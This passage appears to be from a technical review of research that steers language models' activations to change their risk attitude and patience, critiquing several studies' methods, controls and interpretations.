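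Some of the published samples don't fit the risk interpretation. When Zhu and colleagues used the price vector to push Gemma towards caution, it called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing". When they pushed it the other way, it called riding "rewarding but risky". The cautious push also made Gemma call cheating "absolutely wrong", while the opposite push made it call stealing a cable connection "slightly unethical". The vector may therefore control how emphatic the wording is. This is plausible because the activations behind it come from a prompt that asked for one word describing how appealing a gamble was. A handful of samples can't settle this, but counting intensifiers across all the completions would be an easy check.

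### One direction or several?

The table gives the layer at which each vector had its largest effect. The last column comes from a replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct.

| Vector | Choices, 9B | Ratings, 9B | Ratings, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of choices | 39 | 8 | 15 |
| Stated prices | 39 | 28 | 15 |
| Risk and safety words | 41 | 2 | 3 |

Each layer has its own regression, so "the chain vector" is 42 vectors. The vector at layer 39 moved choices best, while the one at layer 8 moved ratings best. These two could still point in nearly the same direction, because what a layer adds to the residual stream can persist through later layers. Zhu and colleagues do not report their cosine similarity. A fairer test of whether a single direction moves both would select the layer and vector using choices, then apply that vector unchanged to the ratings.

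Zhu and colleagues suggest that Gemma, like people, perceives risk before it decides what to do. That is possible, but they used the same multipliers at every layer. If activations are shorter at layer 8 than at layer 39, the same multiplier pushes them relatively harder at layer 8, and the ratings may just be responding to the stronger push. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each push to the typical length of activations at its layer.

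The chain and price vectors also differ early in the model, although both regressions used the same activations and were meant to capture the same preferences over the same gambles. The correlation between the vectors was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. At layer 1, adding one vector therefore partly amounts to subtracting the other. The regressions there may have picked up incidental features of the text, because layer 1 has done little to combine the numbers in the prompt. The vectors were still almost uncorrelated at layer 10, close to where the chain vector best moved ratings.

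Zhu and colleagues interpret the rising correlation as convergence in how the vectors influence behaviour. A shared representation of preference would produce this pattern, but a shared output would too, because late activations largely determine the next word and both regressions used activations from the one-word prompt. Even at layer 41, where the correlation is 0.64, each vector accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other's weights.

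### The missing control and the smaller model

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare these effects with those of random vectors, and the abstract of the published version from Zhu and colleagues does not mention such a comparison. Without one, it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to risk. In Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, a random unit vector multiplied by 900 typically has a component of about 15 units along any given direction, including the one that separates "A" from "B" in the output. Depending on the scale of the activations, that might be enough to change a close choice.

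The word vector partly serves as a control. It had the same length and the same choice of 42 layers but barely moved the choices, so length and layer selection do not guarantee a large effect. But it is only one vector, and it did not come from prompts about gambles. A better control would repeat the Lasso regression after shuffling the density values among the gambles, which would keep the structure of the activations but break their link to preferences. A regression on expected value alone would show how much of the effect comes from money.

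The 2B model chose the risky option 100% of the time on all four gambles, and none of the vectors had a noticeable effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling. A ceiling explains why positive steering did not increase risk-taking, but negative steering could have reduced it and did not. The model may have given the risky option such a high probability that even strong steering did not change its answer. Or, if the gamble was always option A, it may have been answering "A" every time.

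The vectors did change the 2B model's ratings. The chain vector again did best, but the word vector beat the price vector in both directions. Zhu and colleagues say the best layers were at a similar relative depth in the two models. This roughly fits the price vector but not the chain vector, whose best layer was 8 of 42 in one model and 15 of 26 in the other.

### Later experiments with larger models and other methods

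Fan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B with two features from a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary chat data. In their lottery, the model chose between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize that varied. One feature is labeled as a willingness to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal, and the other as risky operations that require caution. Boosting both lowered the prize at which the model switched to the gamble from about 125 tokens to between 65 and 75, depending on the strength of the boost. This result gives some support for a general risk concept that can influence gambling, because the features did not come from gambling data. However, Fan and colleagues did not report boosting each feature alone or boosting unrelated features, so the effect could come from either feature or from the size of the change to the model's activations.

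Risk attitude can explain only switching points above 50 tokens. By the formula from the first section, an agent that values x tokens at x^r switches from the sure 50 tokens to the gamble when the prize reaches 50 × 2^(1/r). A switching point of 125 corresponds to r of about 0.76, and one of 70 to r of about 2.1. As r grows, the switching point approaches 50 but never falls below it, because even an agent that likes risk prefers a sure 50 tokens to a 50% chance of 40.

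Fan and colleagues' probe lowered the switching point to as little as 30, and telling the model that it slightly liked risk lowered it to 20 or 25. In those cases the model picked a gamble whose best outcome was worse than the sure amount. The lottery prompt calls the two options "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", so the interventions may have made the model choose the option labelled "risky" regardless of the amounts. Repeating the experiment with neutral labels would test this. The baseline was also unstable, since the unsteered switching point was about 100, which is risk-neutral, when a different build of the same model gave free-text answers.

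*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses a more realistic choice, between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries, and gradually increases a sparse feature associated with risk aversion. The paper's reason for steering the model rather than telling it to be more risk-averse is that an instruction may also affect how it represents other economic concepts. But the fund's odds aren't stated, so if steering made the model choose Treasuries, the model might have become more pessimistic about shares rather than more risk-averse.

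*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is better placed to separate perception of risk from attitude towards it. In people, anger tends to lower perceived risk and increase risk-taking, while fear does the reverse. The paper examines how steering towards these emotions affects choices between lotteries with stated odds. For four models with up to about 8 billion parameters, it also fits probability-weighting curves, with and without steering towards fear, which describe how much weight the model gives to each stated probability. If fear changes the curve, it affects how the model treats the odds, but if only the choices change, a change in risk attitude is more likely.

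Choosing and testing a vector on the same gambles is less of a concern in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026), which used low-stakes gambles to make Qwen3-8B risk-averse and then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. Steering raised the model's rate of choosing the safe option from 2% to 39%, while fine-tuning on the low-stakes choices raised it to about 70%. Another abstract of the paper reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama. Fine-tuning could have had the larger effect because it does more than add one vector, or because the steering used a poor direction, layer or strength. Comparing the steering vector with the activation shift from fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

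## Steering choices between sooner and later rewards

Mráz and Shenk built a steering vector from answers about plans and priorities, and applying it produced a large change in the advice that Qwen3-32B gives about taking money now or waiting for more. The shared-direction hypothesis predicts this kind of transfer, though here the disposition is impatience instead of risk attitude. It is less clear whether the vector represents time or something that usually accompanies it.

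### A direction from plans and priorities

As in the first section, the vector is a difference of means, here the mean activation for long-term answers minus the mean for short-term answers over 400 training questions. Mráz and Shenk computed one vector at each of seven layers, ranging from layer 24 to layer 48 of the model's 64, and first tested them as probes. On 100 new questions with explicit time words, such as "30 days" or "10 years", the vector at the best layer classified 96% of answers correctly.

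They also wrote 300 implicit questions without time words. One asks what to prioritize first when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture so the failure doesn't recur. Accuracy on these questions was 77%, so the direction probably relies partly on time vocabulary.

To steer, they scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −128 and +128, and added it at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. When the explicit questions offered both answers, the unsteered model chose the long-term one 77% of the time. Steering at layer 44 lowered this to 34% at −128 and raised it to 93% at +128, a gap of 59 percentage points, compared with 37 on the implicit questions. Random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 6 points.

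### The indifference multiplier

In the money task, a user can take one sum now or another after a delay and asks which to choose. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ran from an hour to ten years. Mráz and Shenk repeated each offer at eight scales, with immediate sums from about $30 to $800, which made 768 prompts for each steering setting. For each delay, they estimated the indifference multiplier, the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model is equally likely to recommend either.

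They tested only eight ratios (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100), so they had to interpolate. Suppose that, for a delay of one year, the model always recommends taking the money now at ratios up to 1.5, does so at four of the eight scales at a ratio of 2, and always recommends waiting at ratios of 5 or more. Each ratio stands for an interval that ends halfway to its neighbours on a logarithmic scale, so the interval for 2 runs from √(1.5 × 2) = 1.73 to √(2 × 5) = 3.16. The model recommends taking the money now below 1.73 and half the time within the interval, so the multiplier is the interval's logarithmic midpoint, √(1.73 × 3.16) = 2.34.

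The table gives the results for steering at layer 40, with the multiplier averaged over the 12 delays. The last column roughly converts that average into the discount rate k from the first section. It gives the k at which an agent following the formula exactly would have the same average multiplier, with each multiplier capped at 100.

| Steering | Average multiplier | Advice to wait | Approximate k |
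|---|---|---|---|
| −128 (short-term) | 8.34 | 36% | 0.08 |
| None | 2.67 | 55% | 0.007 |
| +128 (long-term) | 1.12 | 80% | 0.0002 |

The human benchmark of k = 0.013 would give an average multiplier of about 3.5, so the unsteered model is somewhat more patient than the benchmark. Steering can make it several times more impatient or far more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that two smaller Qwen3 models were patient, with discount rates below 0.005 on a standard questionnaire.

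The effect was largest at long delays. At ten years, the multiplier was more than 56 times as high with short-term steering as with long-term steering, compared with a median ratio of 4.9 across delays. The ten-year ratio is a lower bound because, with short-term steering, the model recommended the immediate money in every valid reply, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. The multiplier was therefore recorded as 100, the top of the scale. With long-term steering, it was about 1.8, which corresponds to a return of roughly 6% a year and would be ordinary financial advice.

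An indifference multiplier makes most sense if the model switches once from "now" to "later" as the later sum grows, but many models don't. *Sparks of Rationality* tested models with sums of up to about $85 and found that most did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose. Mráz and Shenk also saw local reversals in Qwen's choices, so they averaged over all the ratios instead of looking for a single switching point. The raw choices shifted in the same direction as the averages.

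### How large a push, and at which layer?

A push of strength 128 is large enough that it can change the advice whatever its direction. The model's activations had an average length of 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48, so the push was between 36% and 63% of their length. With one random vector per layer, the multiplier at −128 was between 0.39 and 1.69 times the multiplier at +128. At the low end, the random push changed the threshold about 2.6-fold, opposite to the real vectors' effect. With the real vectors, the ratio was between 4.55 and 14.46, and short-term steering raised the threshold at all seven layers.

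This control, which Zhu and colleagues' work on gambles lacked, makes the result for time much firmer. Mráz and Shenk made each random vector perpendicular to the real one, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. Random vectors also mostly point in directions along which activations vary little. A stricter control would use a difference-of-means vector from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and informal answers.

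The best layer for one task was not the best for the other. The middle columns of the next table give the gap, in percentage points, in long-term choices between the best positive and best negative steering. The last column gives the average money multiplier at −128 divided by the average at +128, from runs in which the model sampled its replies.

| Layer | Explicit questions | Implicit questions | Money multiplier ratio |
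|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 38 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 38 | 15 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59 | 37 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 26 | 15 | 7.2 |

Layer 44 had by far the largest effect on questions like those in the training set and the smallest effect on money. Perhaps the vector at layer 44 acts mainly on the kind of answer it came from, while the vectors at layers 32 and 36 act on something more general. Each layer has its own vector, so the table can't show whether the difference comes from the vector or from where it enters the model. Either way, someone who chose the layer by its effect on the training task would underestimate the transfer to money.

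### Planning trips

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether the layer-40 vector affects planning ability, using TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must write itineraries that fit a budget and other constraints. They measured the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed on 180 requests. Moderate long-term steering raised this share, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering both lowered it.

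They suggest that +128 pushes the model so far from its usual activations that its writing becomes less coherent. This seems plausible, but it also means that the strength used for the main money results harms the model at another task. The improvement at moderate strengths is weak evidence that the vector concerns time, because they don't know which checks the steered model newly passed and report no results for random vectors on this test. A vector that made the model's writing more thorough could have the same effect.

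### Reading at layer 26, steering at layer 22

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. They trained logistic-regression probes on implicit pairs, and accuracy peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. The layer-26 probe was still more than 95% accurate on explicit pairs, so it did not depend on the vocabulary of its training set. But accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0, where the model has done little more than process individual words, so a probe can often get the answer from vocabulary alone, even without time words.

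They then took the difference of means at layer 26, scaled it to length 1 and added it at layers 19 to 27 in turn. It worked best at layers 19 to 22. Their score is the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, over 20 new questions. Adding the vector at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the score from 0.17 to 1.39. They describe this increase of 1.22 as a 3.4-fold rise in the relative odds of the long-term answer, since e^1.22 is about 3.4.

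That figure is an average per token. If both answers were ten tokens long, the odds of the whole long-term answer would rise by a factor of 3.4^10, or roughly 200,000. So we can't tell from the score how often the steered model would choose the long-term option, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not measure the steered model's discount rate either.

The best layers for reading and for steering may also differ for mundane reasons. A push at layer 19 passes through more of the network than one at layer 26. The steering tests also used the same strengths at every layer, so the earlier pushes may have been relatively larger, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of layers. The tests did not include random vectors, which would show whether a push in any direction has more effect at layer 19.

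In a second test, the steered model answered 13 open questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22 with a strength of 50, steering towards the long term raised the average rating by 2.2 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 4.0. The model wrote about resilience and redesign when steered towards the long term, and about staying calm and dealing with urgent problems first when steered towards the short term. Claude was instructed to look for time-related keywords, so the ratings partly measure style. At a strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

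Even without steering, a clear internal representation did not guarantee sensible choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and told it to choose the best option for a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option could pay out in time, but the model chose the second in about half of cases, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options were listed.

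### Time horizon on a curve

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied how the model represents the deadline itself by varying it from one second to 500 years across 4,588 prompts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which activations vary most. On the first two axes, the deadlines appeared in order from short to long along a bent path.

To see why this matters for steering, suppose that a day is at (1, 0), a year at (0, 1) and a century at (−1, 0), all on a semicircle. The direction from shortest to longest is (−1, 0), and the three points project onto it at −1, 0 and 1, so a linear probe would put them in the right order. Adding this direction to a day once gives (0, 0), which has the same projection as a year but is a distance of 1 from every point on the semicircle. Adding it a second time gives exactly a century, and adding it a third time gives (−2, 0), which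 is off the curve again.

A straight vector can thus switch a model between two extremes without producing the values in between. Its effect also depends on the starting point, because the curve runs parallel to the vector near a year but at right angles to it near a day. If impatience had this shape, no single direction would smoothly increase it, although a probe could appear to find one.

The curve shows how the model represents deadlines, though, and an agent can represent the difference between a year and a century without caring much about either. In the money task, stronger steering produced larger changes in both directions, so a straight vector did give rough, graded control there. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that, over the few tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, the activations go from an ordered range of deadlines to two clusters, one for each choice.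 A straight direction is a natural way to describe the difference between two clusters.

The evidence for the curve is tentative. The first two axes captured 74% to 87% of the variation at the main positions, but the claim rests on how the plots look, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that flattening 2,560 dimensions into two can distort shapes. They also report that the direction for deadlines reverses between positions in the prompt. This reversal may be an artifact, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and they fitted the components separately at each position. They matched signs between neighbouring layers or positions, but a better test would be to apply the direction from one position unchanged at another.

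They suggest that the output becomes incoherent at a strength of 60 because the push leaves the nearly straight part of the curve, but the size of the push alone might explain it. Before scaling, the difference between the long-term and short-term averages had a length of 30, so a strength of 60 moves activations twice the typical gap between the two kinds of answer. Comparing this straight push with one of the same length that follows the curve would help separate the two explanations.

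### When an average difference fails

A difference of means always yields a vector, even if the examples share no direction. Braun studied when such vectors work, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and Llama 2-7B-Chat. One set concerns impatience and includes a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. For each question, Braun recorded the activation with the impatient answer filled in and again with the patient one, then subtracted the patient activation from the impatient one. The steering vector is the average of 250 such differences.

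The main predictor of success was how well the individual differences agreed with their average. Suppose one set has the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.98 with it. A second set has the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5), which are just as long, but their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.20 with it. Averaging the second set cancels most of the difference between the two answers in each pair, so the resulting vector describes both pairs poorly.

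The length of the average difference vector is a simple check for this problem. If all the differences have the same length L and their average has length s, their mean cosine with the average is s/L. In Braun's most steerable sets, the typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector, which implies a mean cosine of around 0.5. In the least steerable sets, it was more than four times as long, which implies a mean cosine below 0.25.

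Even when steering worked on average, it shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. An earlier paper on this work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports a share of 29% to 43%, depending on the format of the training prompts. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the same sets tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. Braun therefore attributes most of the unreliability to how the model represents the behaviour, which better prompts won't fix. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model.

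Braun's second predictor was how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. The results for Qwen3-32B fit this, since steering had a larger effect on the explicit questions, where the separation was greater. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, the 96% accuracy on these questions means that the two averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, while the 77% accuracy on the others means about 1.5. This is only one comparison, and the accuracies come from different layers than the best steering result. Mráz and Shenk also report only overall rates, so a large average shift could hide many individual questions that moved the wrong way.

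### Patience or abstraction?

Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may control the more abstract and preventive style of long-term answers rather than time itself. Some results for the smaller model support this interpretation. Steering changed the vocabulary of its open-ended answers, and a probe trained on short-term and long-term answers also detected errors in mathematical reasoning better than chance, a task with no obvious connection to time.

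The money task is the best evidence that steering does change the discount rate. Its prompts differ only in the sums and delays, and $200 in 30 days is no more abstract than $100 now. The effect also grew with the delay, as expected from a change in discount rate, which would have little effect at an hour and a large one at ten years. If steering simply favoured the later option, it might raise or lower the threshold by a similar factor at every delay. The values of k in the first table imply a median ratio of about 6 between the two steered thresholds, not far from the 4.9 that Mráz and Shenk found.

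The fit doesn't rule out other explanations. The prompt always mentions the immediate sum first, and the later sum is never smaller, so steering that only pushed the model towards the second option or the larger number would look like patience. When the two sums are equal, recommending the wait suggests a bias rather than patience. The grid includes such offers, but they barely affect the multiplier because a ratio of 1 represents only the interval from 1 to 1.005. Reversing the order of the options would be another easy check.

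Abstraction could also cause the patience. A model pushed towards the style of a strategic adviser may recommend waiting because strategic advisers usually do. One direction would then affect both planning and money, as the shared-direction hypothesis requires, but calling it a direction for impatience would be misleading, because it might not change an impatient choice that didn't call for advice.

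A different kind of training pair, used in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), could help settle this. Both options appear in the prompt, and the two texts differ only in a single token, the letter of the chosen answer. Braun's question about $10 now or $100 in a week has this form. A vector from such pairs could not pick up a difference in writing style between long and short answers, because the rest of the text is identical. It might pick up the letters instead, so the impatient answer would have to be A as often as B. If that vector also changed which plans a model preferred, abstraction would be a much less likely explanation for the transfer.

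## One intervention tested on two risk tasks and two questionnaires

If a single direction governs risk attitude, adding it to a model's activations should change the model's choices in more than one game, and probably also its answers about its own risk attitude. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by building directions in nine ways and measuring how each affected four models on two risk tasks and two questionnaires. Directions built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the questionnaire answers but not the choices. Directions built from a model's own choices changed its choices, but almost only in the task they came from. Directions built from task instructions changed both choices and questionnaire answers, though most of their effect on choices came from wording about quantity.

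The idea grew out of experiments with prompts. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models personas changed how they described themselves but had little consistent effect on their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) then asked 11 models about their intentions in a card game before they played it. Within one conversation, stated intentions correlated with play at 0.22, while broad personality scores did not predict play. But a model that can see its earlier answers may stick to them. In separate conversations the two prompts differ, and any mismatch might come from that difference. Steering avoids both problems because researchers can add the same vector in separate conversations.

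### The tasks and the questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Turning over a gain card adds points, while turning over a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player then loses that money. In both tasks, the model had to state in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many pumps it would make.

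Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability that the model gave to each possible number, rather than sampling answers, and calculated the log-odds of going more than halfway. For the cards, this is ln P(more than 16) − ln P(16 or fewer). A rise in the probability of going more than halfway from 40% to 60% increases the log-odds by about 0.8.

Halfway is a sensible threshold. With one loss card in the deck, the chance that k cards are all safe is (32 − k)/32. If a loss card also wipes out the round's gains, as one of the prompts states, turning over k cards worth g points each earns an average of g × k × (32 − k)/32 points, before any penalty. This average is highest at 16 cards, and penalties or extra loss cards lower the optimal number. Under that rule, a model that turns over more than 16 cards takes more risk than a risk-neutral player ever would.

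The first questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race or riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The second, the BFI-44, has 44 statements about personality, none of which mention risk. Kocielnik and colleagues turned the answers into a risk score using the finding that human risk-takers tend to be more extraverted and open to experience, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious.

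### Four sources of directions

The nine methods fall into four families:

- Task instructions. One method contrasts a command to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible with a command to be cautious and flip very few. Another contrasts stated intentions to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy.
- Own choices. The researchers showed the model 32 card boards with different odds and stakes, sorted them by how many cards the model itself expected to turn over, and took the difference of means between the upper and lower halves. A second method fits a logistic probe to 60 boards.
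- Risk descriptions. Three methods contrast kinds of people, for example someone who happily bets a large sum on one hand of cards and someone who never gambles.
- Personality profiles. Two methods contrast outgoing, imaginative and careless people with quiet, conventional and conscientious ones, without mentioning risk.

The first two families refer to a particular task, so each has one version for the card task and another for the balloon task. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

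Kocielnik and colleagues added each direction at several middle layers, scaled by how much the model's activations normally vary along it in that task. They measured the effect as the difference between the score with the direction added and the score with it subtracted by the same amount. They then divided this by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random directions in the same model. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations beyond the random directions' average effect, in the intended direction. The 3.5 threshold comes from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, because there were eight random directions.

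These units matter because some models respond much more strongly to steering than others. On the card task, effects varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random directions ranked the models in nearly the same order. The adjustment failed for DOSPERT, where the models that responded most to real directions were not the ones that responded most to random ones. Averages across models are therefore less trustworthy for that questionnaire.

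The random pushes may also have been shorter than the pushes they were compared with. Kocielnik and colleagues describe them as matched in length, but their published procedure scales each direction by how much activations vary along it, and activations usually vary less along a random direction than along one built from a real contrast. Shorter random pushes would exaggerate the positive results below, but they would not explain the null ones.

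### Describing a risk-taker and acting like one

The table shows the median effect of each family, against a threshold of 3.5. For task instructions and own choices, the tasks column covers only directions built from the same task.

| Source of the direction | Tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
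| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Five methods use descriptions of people. Across their 40 combinations of method, model and task, the effect on choices never passed the threshold, but the effect on questionnaire answers did in 31 of the 40 corresponding combinations. Own-choice directions changed choices in all 16 combinations. Task instructions changed choices in 11 of 16 combinations and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32.

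Kocielnik and colleagues tested steering strengths from half to eight times the main one. At every strength, the average effect of description-based directions on choices stayed within the range of random directions. A few individual results fell outside that range, and some were opposite to the intended effect. For instance, at twice the main strength, the direction built from descriptions of risky activities made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

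Giving the models the same texts as prompts typically had effects 11 times as large as steering at the main strength, but the description prompts still acted mostly on the questionnaires. In the median case, only 15% of their combined effect fell on the tasks, compared with 51% for the task instructions. The steering results therefore can't be explained simply by steering being too weak a method.

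The questionnaire results are less uniform than the count of 31 suggests. In Qwen and OLMo, a direction built from descriptions of thrill-seekers clearly raised the risk score on the BFI-44 but not on DOSPERT, which asks directly about risky activities. Another direction, built from replies the model gave while playing a bold or a cautious character, raised scores on all five personality traits, including conscientiousness, which is lower in human risk-takers. It seems to have made the model agree with more statements about itself rather than describe itself as a risk-taker.

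### From cards to balloons

The own-choice directions are the most relevant to the shared-direction hypothesis, because they come from behaviour and strongly affect it. Both tasks involve deciding how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it, so a direction for risk attitude taken from one should also affect choices in the other. The next table gives the changes in log-odds.

| Built from | Method | Effect on the same task | Effect on the other task |
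|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Cards | Probe | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Balloon | Difference of means | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| Balloon | Probe | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Overall, the directions kept 7% of their effect on the other task (95% interval 3% to 13%). This may be an overestimate, because the calculation uses absolute values and so counts effects in the wrong direction as transfer.

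One explanation is that these directions represent how favourable the board is, not an attitude to risk. A model will plan to turn over more cards when there are few loss cards and the gains are large, so sorting boards by the planned number also sorts them by how favourable they are. Adding the direction might then make the model treat a bad board as a good one and turn over more cards, with no change in its risk attitude. The effect would not transfer to the balloon task because information about loss cards would be of little use there. Fan and colleagues' probe has the same weakness, since it may have detected large prizes instead of a willingness to gamble. One could avoid this problem by comparing activations from the same board when the model leans towards more cards and when it leans towards fewer, for instance by varying an irrelevant system prompt.

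The scaling of the push could also have reduced the transfer. Kocielnik and colleagues scaled each push by the normal variation along its direction, which they recalculated for every task. If activations had a standard deviation of 2 along the card direction during the card task but only 0.5 during the balloon task, the push would be a quarter as long in the balloon task. Some shrinkage is likely, because they chose the card direction to separate card boards. Repeating the transfer test with pushes of equal length would show how much this matters.

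Poor transfer is also a common problem with steering vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested vectors for writing style in the setting used to build them and in summaries and emails. Their strength changed considerably between settings. Vectors for second-person narrative and for text organised under headers transferred poorly, while the one for a tweet-like style became stronger. So the 7% figure shows that these particular vectors are tied to their tasks, but a shared direction could exist that neither method found. The betting directions that Lee and colleagues took from three gambling games did resemble one another, though their effects across games were mixed.

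This result would not surprise psychologists. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including the card task, the balloon task and a version of DOSPERT. The average correlation was 0.08 among behavioural tasks, 0.20 among self-reports of willingness to take risks, and 0.06 between the two. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures and found average correlations of 0.20 among behavioural tasks and 0.41 among self-reports, but about 0.1 or less between types. Differences in reliability (how consistently a measure scores the same person) explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, although people often score differently when they repeat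 a behavioural task.

The comparison has limits because a correlation across people differs from the effect of an intervention on one model. Two tasks could both depend on a person's risk attitude and still correlate weakly if skill or misunderstanding affected the scores more. Steering directly tests whether the tasks depend on risk attitude, provided the direction represents it.

### Risk, or just a larger number?

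In both tasks, choosing a larger number is riskier. The command to take maximum risks also includes an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction derived from that command might represent only a request for large numbers.

To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions from surface cues. One contrasts "always turn over many cards" with "few cards", with no mention of risk or reward. Another contrasts large and small numbers in answers to ordinary questions, such as how many copies to print. Others change only the nouns and keep the count fixed, or use numerals alone. Five are based on questionnaire cues, including the format of a rating scale and agreement with the statements being scored.

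The quantity directions had larger effects than the risk command they were meant to check. The card-quantity direction changed the card task about one and a half times as much as the risk command did, and the pump-quantity direction changed the balloon task nearly three times as much. In all four models, the risk command was more similar to the card-quantity direction than to the other direction built from task instructions, with cosines of 0.45 and 0.38 in one model.

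The researchers then removed all 12 surface-cue directions from each steering vector before adding it. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), while the own-choice vectors kept 74%. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues, which alone reduced the task-instruction effect to 43%. Removing only the fixed-count noun direction did not reduce it. An averaging method that gives more weight to large effects puts the remaining effect at 14% instead of 32%. The remaining effect did not pass the threshold for choices at any steering strength. The same edited vectors kept about 60% of their effect on the questionnaires.

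One set of removals shortened the task-instruction vectors by only 5% but reduced their effect on choices by 59%. By Pythagoras's theorem, a vector that loses 5% of its length had a component along the removed directions equal to √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of its original length. If later layers respond strongly to that component, most of the effect can depend on it.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that any surface cue they missed would make the remaining 32% too high. But it could also be too low, because players take more risk in this game by turning over more cards. The researchers acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy, so removing the idea of "many cards" may remove some genuine risk-taking along with the shortcut. Asking the model how many cards to leave face down would distinguish a direction for risk, which should lower the number, from a direction for quantity,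 which should raise it.

Quantity may affect the questionnaires as well. None of the DOSPERT items is reverse-scored, so a tendency to give high ratings looks like a taste for risk. The BFI-44 guards against this by reverse-scoring 16 of its items, but the quantity directions still changed its risk score about as much as some of the description-based directions did. Removing the surface cues left each of the three families that affect self-reports with about two-thirds of its effect.

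### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

Directions for choices overlap slightly with directions for self-reports. To test whether this overlap matters, Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each direction everything it shared with the families that affect the other kind of output. Task-instruction directions then kept 97% of their effect on choices and 102% of their effect on self-reports, and own-choice directions kept 92% of their effect on choices. Combining the two kinds of direction can make a model's report and its behaviour agree or diverge.

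The next table shows how much of each effect remained when the researchers removed the directions of other families that affect the same output, either from the steering vector or from the model's activations at every layer and token. The figures in the self-report rows are averages over removals of one family at a time.

| Effect | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|
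| Task instructions on choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on choices | 92% | 40% |
| Risk descriptions on self-reports | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles on self-reports | 76% | 32% |

An example shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are two steering vectors, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). A later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, and the answer depends only on the second, so both vectors change the answer. Because the vectors are perpendicular, removing B's direction from A leaves A and its effect unchanged. But removing B's direction from the activations keeps the second coordinate at zero, so A no longer changes the answer. The two vectors enter the computation at different points but depend on the same later step.

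That later step may have nothing to do with risk and might instead turn any inclination into a number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the 12 surface-cue directions from the activations, steering no longer affected self-reports, while removing 12 random directions left 99% of the effect. Removing the surface-cue directions also changed the models' answers when there was no steering, so it probably disrupted how they produce ratings.

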